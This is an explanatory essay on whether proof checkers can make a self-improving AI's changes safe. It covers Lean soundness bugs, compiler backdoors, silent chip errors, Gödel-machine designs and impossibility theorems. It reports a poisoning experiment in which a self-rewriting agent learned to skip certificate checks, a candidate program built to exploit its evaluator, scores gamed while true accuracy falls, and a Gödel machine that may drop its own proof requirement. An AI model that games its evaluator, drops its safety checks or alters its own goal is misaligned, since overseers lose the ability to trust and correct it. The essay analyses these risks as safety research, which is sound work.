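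The study covers only three research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues may have missed bugs in parts they examined less closely. But the code and specifications where they found bugs were usually only a few hundred lines long, short enough to test thoroughly. Their testing tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

A test in April 2026 gave a similar result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a library that compresses files, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent's attack on the library. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that the agent would not know the code was verified. More than 105 million test runs revealed no memory faults in the verified code.

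They did reveal two faults elsewhere. Lean's runtime could reserve too little memory for a very large array and then write past the end of it. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files accepted the size listed in a file for its contents without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory. Nobody had stated or proved any theorem about that part.

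The runtime fault is the more worrying of the two for a self-improving AI. A checker that runs on Lean's runtime has to read proof files from an untrusted program, and a memory fault might let such a file interfere with the checker before the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 also relied on a flaw outside the kernel. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For some extreme inputs, its logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean can evaluate an expression by following the definition or, if the user asks for *native evaluation*, by running the compiled code. Using both methods on the same expression produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

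When a proof uses native evaluation, Lean adds the compiled code's answer to the theory as an axiom, and here the axiom was false. A fault in ordinary software had made the theory unsound, so P3 failed as well as P4. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report. A gate can avoid such faults by checking which axioms each proof depends on and rejecting any proof that uses an axiom outside a fixed list.

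### Thompson's attack and two answers to it

A proof that covers only source code cannot rule out Ken Thompson's 1984 attack, in which an altered compiler secretly passes a backdoor on to every later compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than a statement that it is free of backdoors.

Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes how to detect the attack with a second compiler. Let s be the suspect compiler's source code and A the machine code that people run. The method tests whether A matches s.

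1. Translate s with an independent compiler, D, and call the result B. If D is honest, B behaves as s prescribes. Its machine code will probably look very different from A, because D has its own way of generating code.
2. Translate s again, this time with B, and call the result B′.
3. Compare B′ with A, bit by bit.

If the compiler produced A by faithfully translating its own source code, then A and B are two versions of the same program. They produce the same output from the same input, so B′ is identical to A. If A contains a hidden alteration that D and B lack, B′ does not match A.

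A match proves that compiler A corresponds to its source code s only if, as Wheeler says, "certain other assumptions hold". The compiler must give the same output every time it translates the same program, and the second compiler, D, must not contain a matching backdoor. An attacker would therefore have to tamper with both compilers, which the makers can make harder by keeping their choice of D secret. A match does not show that s itself is correct.

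In a mailing-list discussion of the dissertation, Evron (2009) observed that the problem extends beyond compilers and that people eventually have to take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that one can reasonably count other components as part of "the compiler" and test them the same way. This makes the attack harder, but the comparison still has to run on some machine.

The other answer is to prove a theorem about the machine code itself. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) explains how CakeML's developers did this in HOL4. The theorem is about particular bytes, which users can compare with their own copy. They still depend on HOL4, which is itself a compiled program. An attacker would now have to corrupt a proof assistant so that it accepts a false theorem about CakeML, and rechecking the proof in a different proof assistant could expose this.

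### Chips that give wrong answers

A *silent data corruption* is a wrong result that a computer produces without an error message. Cosmic rays and radioactive traces in a chip's packaging cause some of these errors by flipping single bits. Companies with large data centres have found that manufacturing defects that factory tests miss are a more common cause.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one chip in 1,000 at Google has a defect that causes silent errors, with rates from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine. Meta (2025) also reports about one device in 1,000, compared with one in a million for random bit flips. According to *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), Meta had already published the one-in-1,000 figure, while earlier studies of simulated faults had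 assumed one in a million.

A defective chip produces correct results most of the time. Mitra and colleagues tested processors known to be defective from two types of machine and found a median rate of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 51 days. Defective AI accelerators had a similar rate while training models. The same chips produced errors repeatedly, but not every time they ran the same program, because errors also depend on temperature, voltage and the chip's internal state.

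Testing a machine before use finds only some of the defects. On one type of Google server, a few days of tests after installation caught 12% of the defective machines, and the rest were found during use. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors from a cluster that ByteDance uses to train AI. In *SDCs in the Wild*, they found that defects often appear as chips age and that the usual tests miss more than 60% of defective devices.

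Memory is easier to protect. An error-correcting code stores extra bits alongside the data so the hardware can detect and repair a flipped bit. Such codes work well for memory, but *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that they do not eliminate silent errors. If a processor adds two numbers wrongly, the code will preserve the wrong sum.

Repeating a calculation on the same chip can reveal a defect. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) found in *ITHICA* that a defective chip can give different results for the same instruction and inputs within one program. Their tool repeats instructions inside ordinary programs and compares the results. It detected 100 defective servers among more than 3,000 that were suspect or known to be defective, and its comparisons caught 39% more than checks of the same programs' final outputs did. This method would miss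 a chip that always gives the same wrong answer.

All these figures are uncertain because they include only chips that someone found to be faulty. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, calls measuring the rate of silent errors a contradiction in terms.

### A worked example, with one machine and with three

Suppose an AI spends one hour checking each successor, on a machine that it picks at random from a fleet like Google's. If one machine in 1,000 is defective, and each defective machine errs at the median rate, the chance of a wrong output during a check is

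p = 0.001 × 0.00082 = 8.2 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 1.2 million. Because the AI picks a new machine each time, the errors are independent, and the chance that N checks all run correctly is (1 − p)ᴺ. The decay that proof was supposed to remove has come back. The theorem about each successor is as true as before, but P4 is false during the check that goes wrong, and the induction does not cover any generation after it.

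With three-way redundancy, the AI runs every check on three machines that it picks separately and accepts the majority result. The majority can be wrong only if at least two machines err during the same check. The probability of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 2 in a trillion, where p is the probability that a single machine errs during a check.

| Number of changes | Chance of at least one failure, one machine | Chance of at least one failure, three machines |
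| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 million | 56% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10 million | 99.97% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 0.2% |

The table is pessimistic because it counts every wrong output as a failure, when most errors would probably crash the checker or make it reject a correct proof. If only one error in 1,000 let a harmful successor through, the 56% in the middle column would apply after a billion changes instead of a million. But the example uses the median error rate, and a few very bad chips could make the average much higher.

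Any one machine has a 0.1% chance of having a defect of this kind, so an AI that always used the same machine would never face a higher risk from such defects, however many checks it ran. But machines wear out. If the AI replaces its machine every five years, the chance that at least one of the first 1,000 is defective is 63%. Random bit flips can also occur on a machine with no defect.

Redundancy works only if the three machines make errors independently. Vavelidou and colleagues point out that a mistake in a chip's design affects most or all of the chips in a batch. Three Pentium processors with the 1994 division error would have returned the same wrong quotient. If one error in 1,000 affected all three machines at once, the risk over a billion changes would rise from 0.2% to 56%, because these shared errors would be about 400 times as frequent as separate errors that happen to coincide.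 The builders can make shared errors less likely by using chips of different designs, with separate power supplies, but if all three machines run the same software, they will still have the same bugs.

Mitra and colleagues warn that extensive redundancy uses too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary computing. Meta repeats some training steps on other machines and stops if the results differ, but this requires more equipment and data traffic. A gate needs far fewer extra resources because only the check has to run three times, not the search for a proof.

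A gate can also require all three machines to accept a successor, since rejecting a good one does little harm and the AI can try again. If the machines' errors are independent, the chance that all three err together at least once in a billion checks is about one in 1.8 billion. Requiring all three to accept does not protect against errors they share.

### Extending the proof down to the processor

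Some researchers have tried to shrink the trusted base by proving more of it correct. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed a simple processor called Silver and proved that its circuit carries out its instructions correctly. They combined this proof with the theorem about CakeML's compiler to connect a program's specification to a circuit description in Verilog, a standard hardware design language. The programs run without an operating system, and the proofs cover the small amount of code that handles their input and output. The team applied the method to the CakeML compiler itself and to a proof checker.

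They list what a user of the system still has to trust, besides the proof assistant:

- the formal model of Verilog, and the code that prints the circuit description as text
- the commercial tool that turns this text into settings for a programmable chip
- the chip, the memory and the circuitry that connects Silver to them
- a script that loads the program into memory, and the separate processor and Linux system that run the script

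Their work also exposed a mistake in the earlier theorem about CakeML, which assumed that the program starts on a machine set up in a certain way. When the team tried to prove that Silver meets this assumption, they found that the part about the alignment of memory addresses contradicted itself. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem applied to no machine. The mistake was easy to fix, but a kernel could never have detected it, because the proof was correct.

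The theorems also allow a program to run out of memory and stop after producing only part of its output, so a gate that uses such a checker must wait for the complete acceptance message.

The earlier Verisoft project proved a more complex processor correct, but relied on an unverified tool to translate the design into Verilog. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. The paper *seL4* reports a proof that the kernel's C code is correct, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct too. For some types of processor, an automatic tool now also verifies the machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Not every proof covers every platform, so users need to check which ones apply to their machine.

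seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the remaining assumptions. They include about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the handling of the processor's caches. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets stay secret does not cover leaks through timing. The developers expect that further proofs could in principle remove these particular gaps, but not the need for some assumptions about the physical world. If a chip is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof's predictions do not apply.

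Voting among copies of a processor can catch a defect in one copy, but it cannot detect design mistakes that all the copies share. A proof about the circuit can rule out those shared mistakes, though not defects in individual copies. Three verified processors would therefore protect a gate much better than three ordinary ones, if they were fast enough. The verified processor Silver took about four hours to compile a one-line program with CakeML, which takes two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor. At that rate, a check that takes an hour on the Intel processor would take 200 days or more on Silver.

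## Improvements that a proof requirement turns away

With faster verified hardware, a proof checker could check more proofs, but it would still reject every successor submitted without one. Some of those successors would be safe and better than the current program.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for an AI behind such a gate is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

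- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the initial software, including the proof searcher itself
- the environment, as far as the builders know how it reacts
- the rewards and costs, and the utility function that combines them
- ordinary arithmetic and probability

The searcher writes a candidate replacement and tries to prove a *target theorem* about it. Let u(switch) be the expected utility if the machine starts the replacement at a stated time, and u(stay) the expected utility if it carries on as it is. The target theorem is

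u(switch) > u(stay).

Once it has a proof, the machine hands control to the replacement, which may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

"Carrying on as it is" includes searching for something better, so a proof that switching now beats staying also proves that switching beats waiting for whatever the searcher would find later. This is why Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal". But it is optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and what this searcher would have found in the time left. A change can be globally optimal in this sense even if there is a far better program that the searcher would never have found a proof for. The claim also holds only if the axioms are true, whereas Schmidhuber assumes only that they are consistent.

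The value of a rewrite depends on everything that follows from it, including later rewrites, so Schmidhuber argues that the first proof covers them all. The induction over generations needs every generation to keep the gate, but Schmidhuber's machine may drop its proof requirement. For example, it may delete its proof searcher to save time if it earns its reward by repeating one simple action forever. It may even change its utility function if it can prove that the change scores higher under the old one.

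Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. This doesn't trouble him, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". He also points out that some proofs are easy. For example, proving that it is worth making a subroutine twice as fast doesn't require calculating the exact utility of making the change or of skipping it. A looser version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, requires the machine to prove only that the change will not make things worse.

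Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, largely because the search for proofs takes too long. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and each program's share of the time shrinks rapidly with its length. If programs use 32 different instructions, one that is 20 instructions long gets about one part in 32²⁰, or 10³⁰. Even if that program could write the required proof in a second, the searcher would need trillions of times the age of the universe to finish running it. The machine can install a better searcher, but only after the initial one finds a proof that justifies the change.

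A cleverer search would help a lot, but no search is fast for every theorem. No computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof for every provable statement. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length, and no program can decide this for every statement. Whatever limit the builders set on proof length, some short theorems will have only longer proofs.

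### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep the self-rewriting but drop the proof requirement. Their system improves a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to such an agent are beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests may help the agent in one set-up and confuse it in another. The effect depends on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to prove whether the tool will help.

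The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent looks through its own results on a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the resulting agent can still edit code, the system scores it on the tasks and adds it to the archive. The language model and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed.

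After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the trial, up from 20.0%. SWE-bench tasks are repairs to real Python projects. The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the same agent, it solved 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with that model, so the changes also helped with a model that the run had not used. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

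Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. A gate requiring an improvement at every step would have ended that line at the first of them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which goes further by guiding its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

The winning agent's test score can overstate its ability. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Some of the best agent's drop may be chance, since there were only 50 tasks, but picking the best of many agents by their scores on the same tasks also partly selects for luck.

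Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) offer a remedy in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They separate the search for changes from the tests that confirm them, and accept a change only with a statistical certificate that it raises a specified score. They also limit the total risk of error across the whole series of changes. One simple way is to give the k-th test a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total. These shares (½, ⅙, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, so a total risk of 1% can cover any number of tests.

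Suppose each test runs the old and new agents on the same fresh tasks, and the new one solves five percentage points more. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can deviate by chance, the first test needs about 4,200 tasks to stay within its share of the risk, and the billionth needs only about 37,000.

The certificate needs far fewer trials than the 300 billion required earlier to confirm a tiny enough failure rate, because it is about an average, and every task provides some evidence about an average. A rewrite that makes an agent do something terrible in one situation in a billion hardly changes its average score, and a test of 37,000 tasks will almost certainly miss that behavior. Statistics can therefore replace a proof that a successor usually does better, but not a proof that it never does a particular thing.

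*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows how such a fault can spread. The experiment used Hyperagents, a system that rewrites both the agent that does the tasks and its own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno slipped in tasks involving websites with self-signed certificates, which browsers normally distrust. The system then added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless, unrelated tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. A gate could have stopped this if someone had thought to put the certificate check in the specification.

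### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

An ideal gate would accept every real improvement and nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such gate exists if it must always reach a verdict and any program can be a candidate.

They use a very simple score. A program gets 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The old program outputs 0, so any program that outputs 1 is an improvement. Now consider a candidate q that works as follows:

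1. It runs the gate on the question of whether q should replace the old program.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

Quining lets q refer to its own code in step 1. If the gate accepts q, then q is no better than the old program and the acceptance is an error. If the gate rejects q, then q is an improvement that the gate has turned away.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. But Rice's theorem shows only that every such gate fails on some program, whereas q is a specific program on which a given gate fails. q is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, and they see it as the formal counterpart of an AI that learns to exploit its evaluator.

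They go on to close several apparent ways out:

- **Searching.** The gate might not have to judge every candidate, only to pick out one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. Put a version of q at the top of the list, have it output 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest with copies of the old program. The searcher then either picks a candidate that is no improvement or misses the only one there is.
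- **Randomising.** The gate might toss coins and give the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time. If it always stops, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. That would be a perfect gate without any coins, which cannot exist.
- **Hiding the gate.** A candidate's designer who can't see the gate's code can't write q. But q still exists, and the designer may learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts.

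A gate that consults a person isn't a program, so the theorems don't apply to it.

### Bounded tests and a falling score

The impossibility disappears if the score has a time limit, for example if a program scores 1 only when it outputs 1 within a million steps. The gate can then run each candidate for a million steps, and if the list of candidates is finite, it can try them all. The trick candidate now fails because it runs the whole gate inside itself. The gate spends up to a million steps on every candidate, so the trick candidate can't finish in time and scores 0.

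But the gate is now reliable only about the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. At first the program answers every task correctly but too slowly to count. Each update makes the program fast on one task, and gives up another task altogether. With ten tasks, the series goes like this:

| Updates accepted | Correct in time (measured score) | Correct but late | Wrong | All correct answers (true score) |
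| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

None of these programs refers to itself or is designed to fool the gate. Pu and colleagues say something similar happens in practice, citing work in which the scores used to decide whether to accept an update rose while an outside measure of correctness fell. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a much larger limit, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the program that proposes the updates adapts to the schedule of checks.

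A proof can do better here because it can establish what a program does after a trillion steps without anyone running it. A gate that required a proof that the true score does not fall would reject the first update in the table. But if the builders wrote the time limit into the specification, the gate would accept every update in the table, each with a correct proof.

### What a proof checker gives up

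Moser and colleagues call a gate *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. A gate can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. Their theorem rules out only having both properties, so it does not refute the case for a proof checker, which does not depend on completeness. They make this point themselves and name the Gödel machine as the standard example of a gate that is sound but must miss infinitely many improvements.

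The proof requirement lets the trick candidate through on a second submission. Suppose q arrives with a file that is supposed to prove that q outputs 1, and q runs the checker on that file, outputting 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it. A sound checker rejects the file, because accepting it would make q output 0 and the theorem false, so q outputs 1. Anyone can now write out that calculation, step by step, as a correct proof that q outputs 1, and submit q again with the new file. Because q still runs the checker on the old file, its output stays the same, and the gate accepts q.

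A proof gate can reject a controller that is safe. Suppose a heater controller must never output more than 80. It responds to every temperature reading with the output 20, and each time it also checks one more possible proof in T, the theory the gate uses. If it ever finds a proof of a contradiction, it outputs 95 from then on. If T is consistent, the controller never finds such a proof, so it is safe. But a proof in T that the output never exceeds 80 would amount to a proof that T is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The gate therefore never accepts this controller. Builders can get it accepted by moving to a stronger theory, but the gate will then reject a controller that looks for contradictions in the stronger theory.

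When the gate rejects a safe controller, the old one keeps running and the limit of 80 still holds. The induction over generations doesn't require the gate to accept every safe controller, so missed improvements limit the AI's ability but don't change its goal. A perfect safety record is therefore no evidence that a gate is useful, because a gate that has never accepted anything has the same record, as does a successor that does nothing.

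### Two broader claims of impossibility

Some recent papers reach conclusions that sound fatal to the whole idea. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) all at once. The result depends heavily on the definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
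- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a program, G, that queries the system about whether G always stops. G runs forever if the system answers yes, and stops at once if it gives any other answer. A system that never makes false claims can't answer yes, because G would then run forever, so G stops. People who trust the system can use this argument to prove that G stops, but the system can never give that answer.

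A sound proof checker is safe in this sense, but the theorem shows that it won't approve some programs that people who trust it can see are fine. This is another case of incompleteness. The builders of a gate are among those people, since they already assume from outside T that T is sound. The definition of AGI is also extremely demanding, because a system that cured every disease would not meet it if it declined to answer about G. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans reason better overall, and a person would be just as stuck on a program that asked that person the same question.

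*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan's later version for a 2026 conference on responsible computing, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new wording is clearly better, since a system could avoid false claims and still do a great deal of harm. The new version also covers checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and it extends the result to systems that only have to give roughly accurate probabilities. Panigrahy and Sharan describe these as worst-case results and note that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

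The second claim goes further. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that an AI can't be both general and verifiably safe. He first shows that no algorithm can certify fixed systems infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. Limiting the question to finite computers doesn't make a universal method possible, because a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no program can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. Again, a proof checker drops the requirement of completeness. Gumbau Mezquita allows that one fixed, finite system can be checked at one moment, although the check may take impossibly long.

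His argument about self-modification applies more directly to the proof requirement. He proves that no algorithm can determine from a system's current safety whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

The theorem is about arbitrary systems, and an AI behind a gate is not an arbitrary system. A simple counterexample to the conclusion is a controller that runs any program f for up to a second, then outputs f's answer or 80, whichever is lower. If f gives no answer in time, the controller outputs 20. A short proof shows that the output never exceeds 80, whatever f is. The AI can keep replacing f forever with programs of any design, and the proof still holds even though the controller's behaviour keeps changing.

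Gumbau Mezquita could reply that he classes proof-carrying code among the methods that give something up, such as the system's freedom to change in any way. But this reply defines a "general" AI as one that could turn into anything, including something dangerous. Unsurprisingly, nobody can certify that such a system will stay safe, and builders have little reason to want that kind of generality.

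### Designing successors for proof

An AI that writes its own successors can avoid most of the cases that these theorems rely on. The controller that looks for contradictions in T is unprovable only because it includes a search that doesn't help heat the house. If the AI removes the search, the remaining controller heats the house just as well and has an easy proof.

The makers can also restrict the kinds of change they allow. If an update may alter only the numbers in the controller's settings table, the gate can check every entry and accept all the safe updates and none of the unsafe ones. So for a narrow enough range of updates, a gate can be complete as well as sound. Which restrictions restore which guarantees is an open problem, according to Moser and colleagues.

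It also helps to require a weaker proof than the Gödel machine does. Schmidhuber wants a proof that each rewrite is worthwhile, which Zhang and colleagues found hopeless for a coding agent. To keep its goal, an AI only needs to prove that its successor still meets the specification. It can use tests to judge whether the successor is better, because a mistake there wastes time but doesn't damage the goal. The program f in the last example could improve by trial and error, within a limit that the AI never has to prove again. Even the two ancestors that scored worse than their parents could have met this requirement.

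AI systems have also become much better at writing proofs. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a vericoding benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications. Language models wrote programs with accepted proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose verifier fills in many proof steps itself, but for only 27% of those in Lean. On an earlier kind of Dafny task, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The same month, Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, in about 25,000 lines of Lean, with guidance from human mathematicians. The ten agents that wrote lean-zip did comparable work on ordinary software. A proof requirement that seemed impractical in 2010 because the proofs took too much work would now turn away far fewer successors.

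### Neural networks

These successes all involve programs or theorems that someone can state precisely and break into steps. Large neural networks, which produce most of the behaviour of today's AI systems, are much harder to prove anything about.

One difficulty in proving things about a neural network is the number of cases. A common type of network consists of units that are either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that rises in proportion to the input. For any given set of "on" units, the network is a simple formula, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Such a network has up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so they needed a method that rules out most of them without examining each one. Later tools handle bigger networks, but a large language model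 has billions of adjustable numbers and a more complicated structure.

Programmers usually have some reason to think their code works, and a proof can follow that reasoning. Training produces a network without any such reasoning to follow. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried to make up for this by working out how very small networks, trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, did the task. They found that understanding a network better led to shorter proofs and tighter guarantees, but that small errors with no apparent pattern added up as the researchers traced the calculation through the network. This made it hard to prove much about the network's accuracy.

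An AI can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving the network outside the proof. The network proposes a heater setting, or a program with its proof, and a small verified program checks the proposal before it takes effect. This works when a simple check can recognise a safe proposal, but not when the AI's safety depends on the network's own judgement, because the goal is then somewhere in the network's billions of numbers, which change with each round of training. Zhang and colleagues avoided the issue by keeping the language model frozen, though they expect future versions to rewrite their own training code. A strict gate would have to reject a retrained network of this kind until somebody found a way to prove that it still had the goal. Until then, the AI would have to do without retraining, which has produced most of the recent progress in AI.
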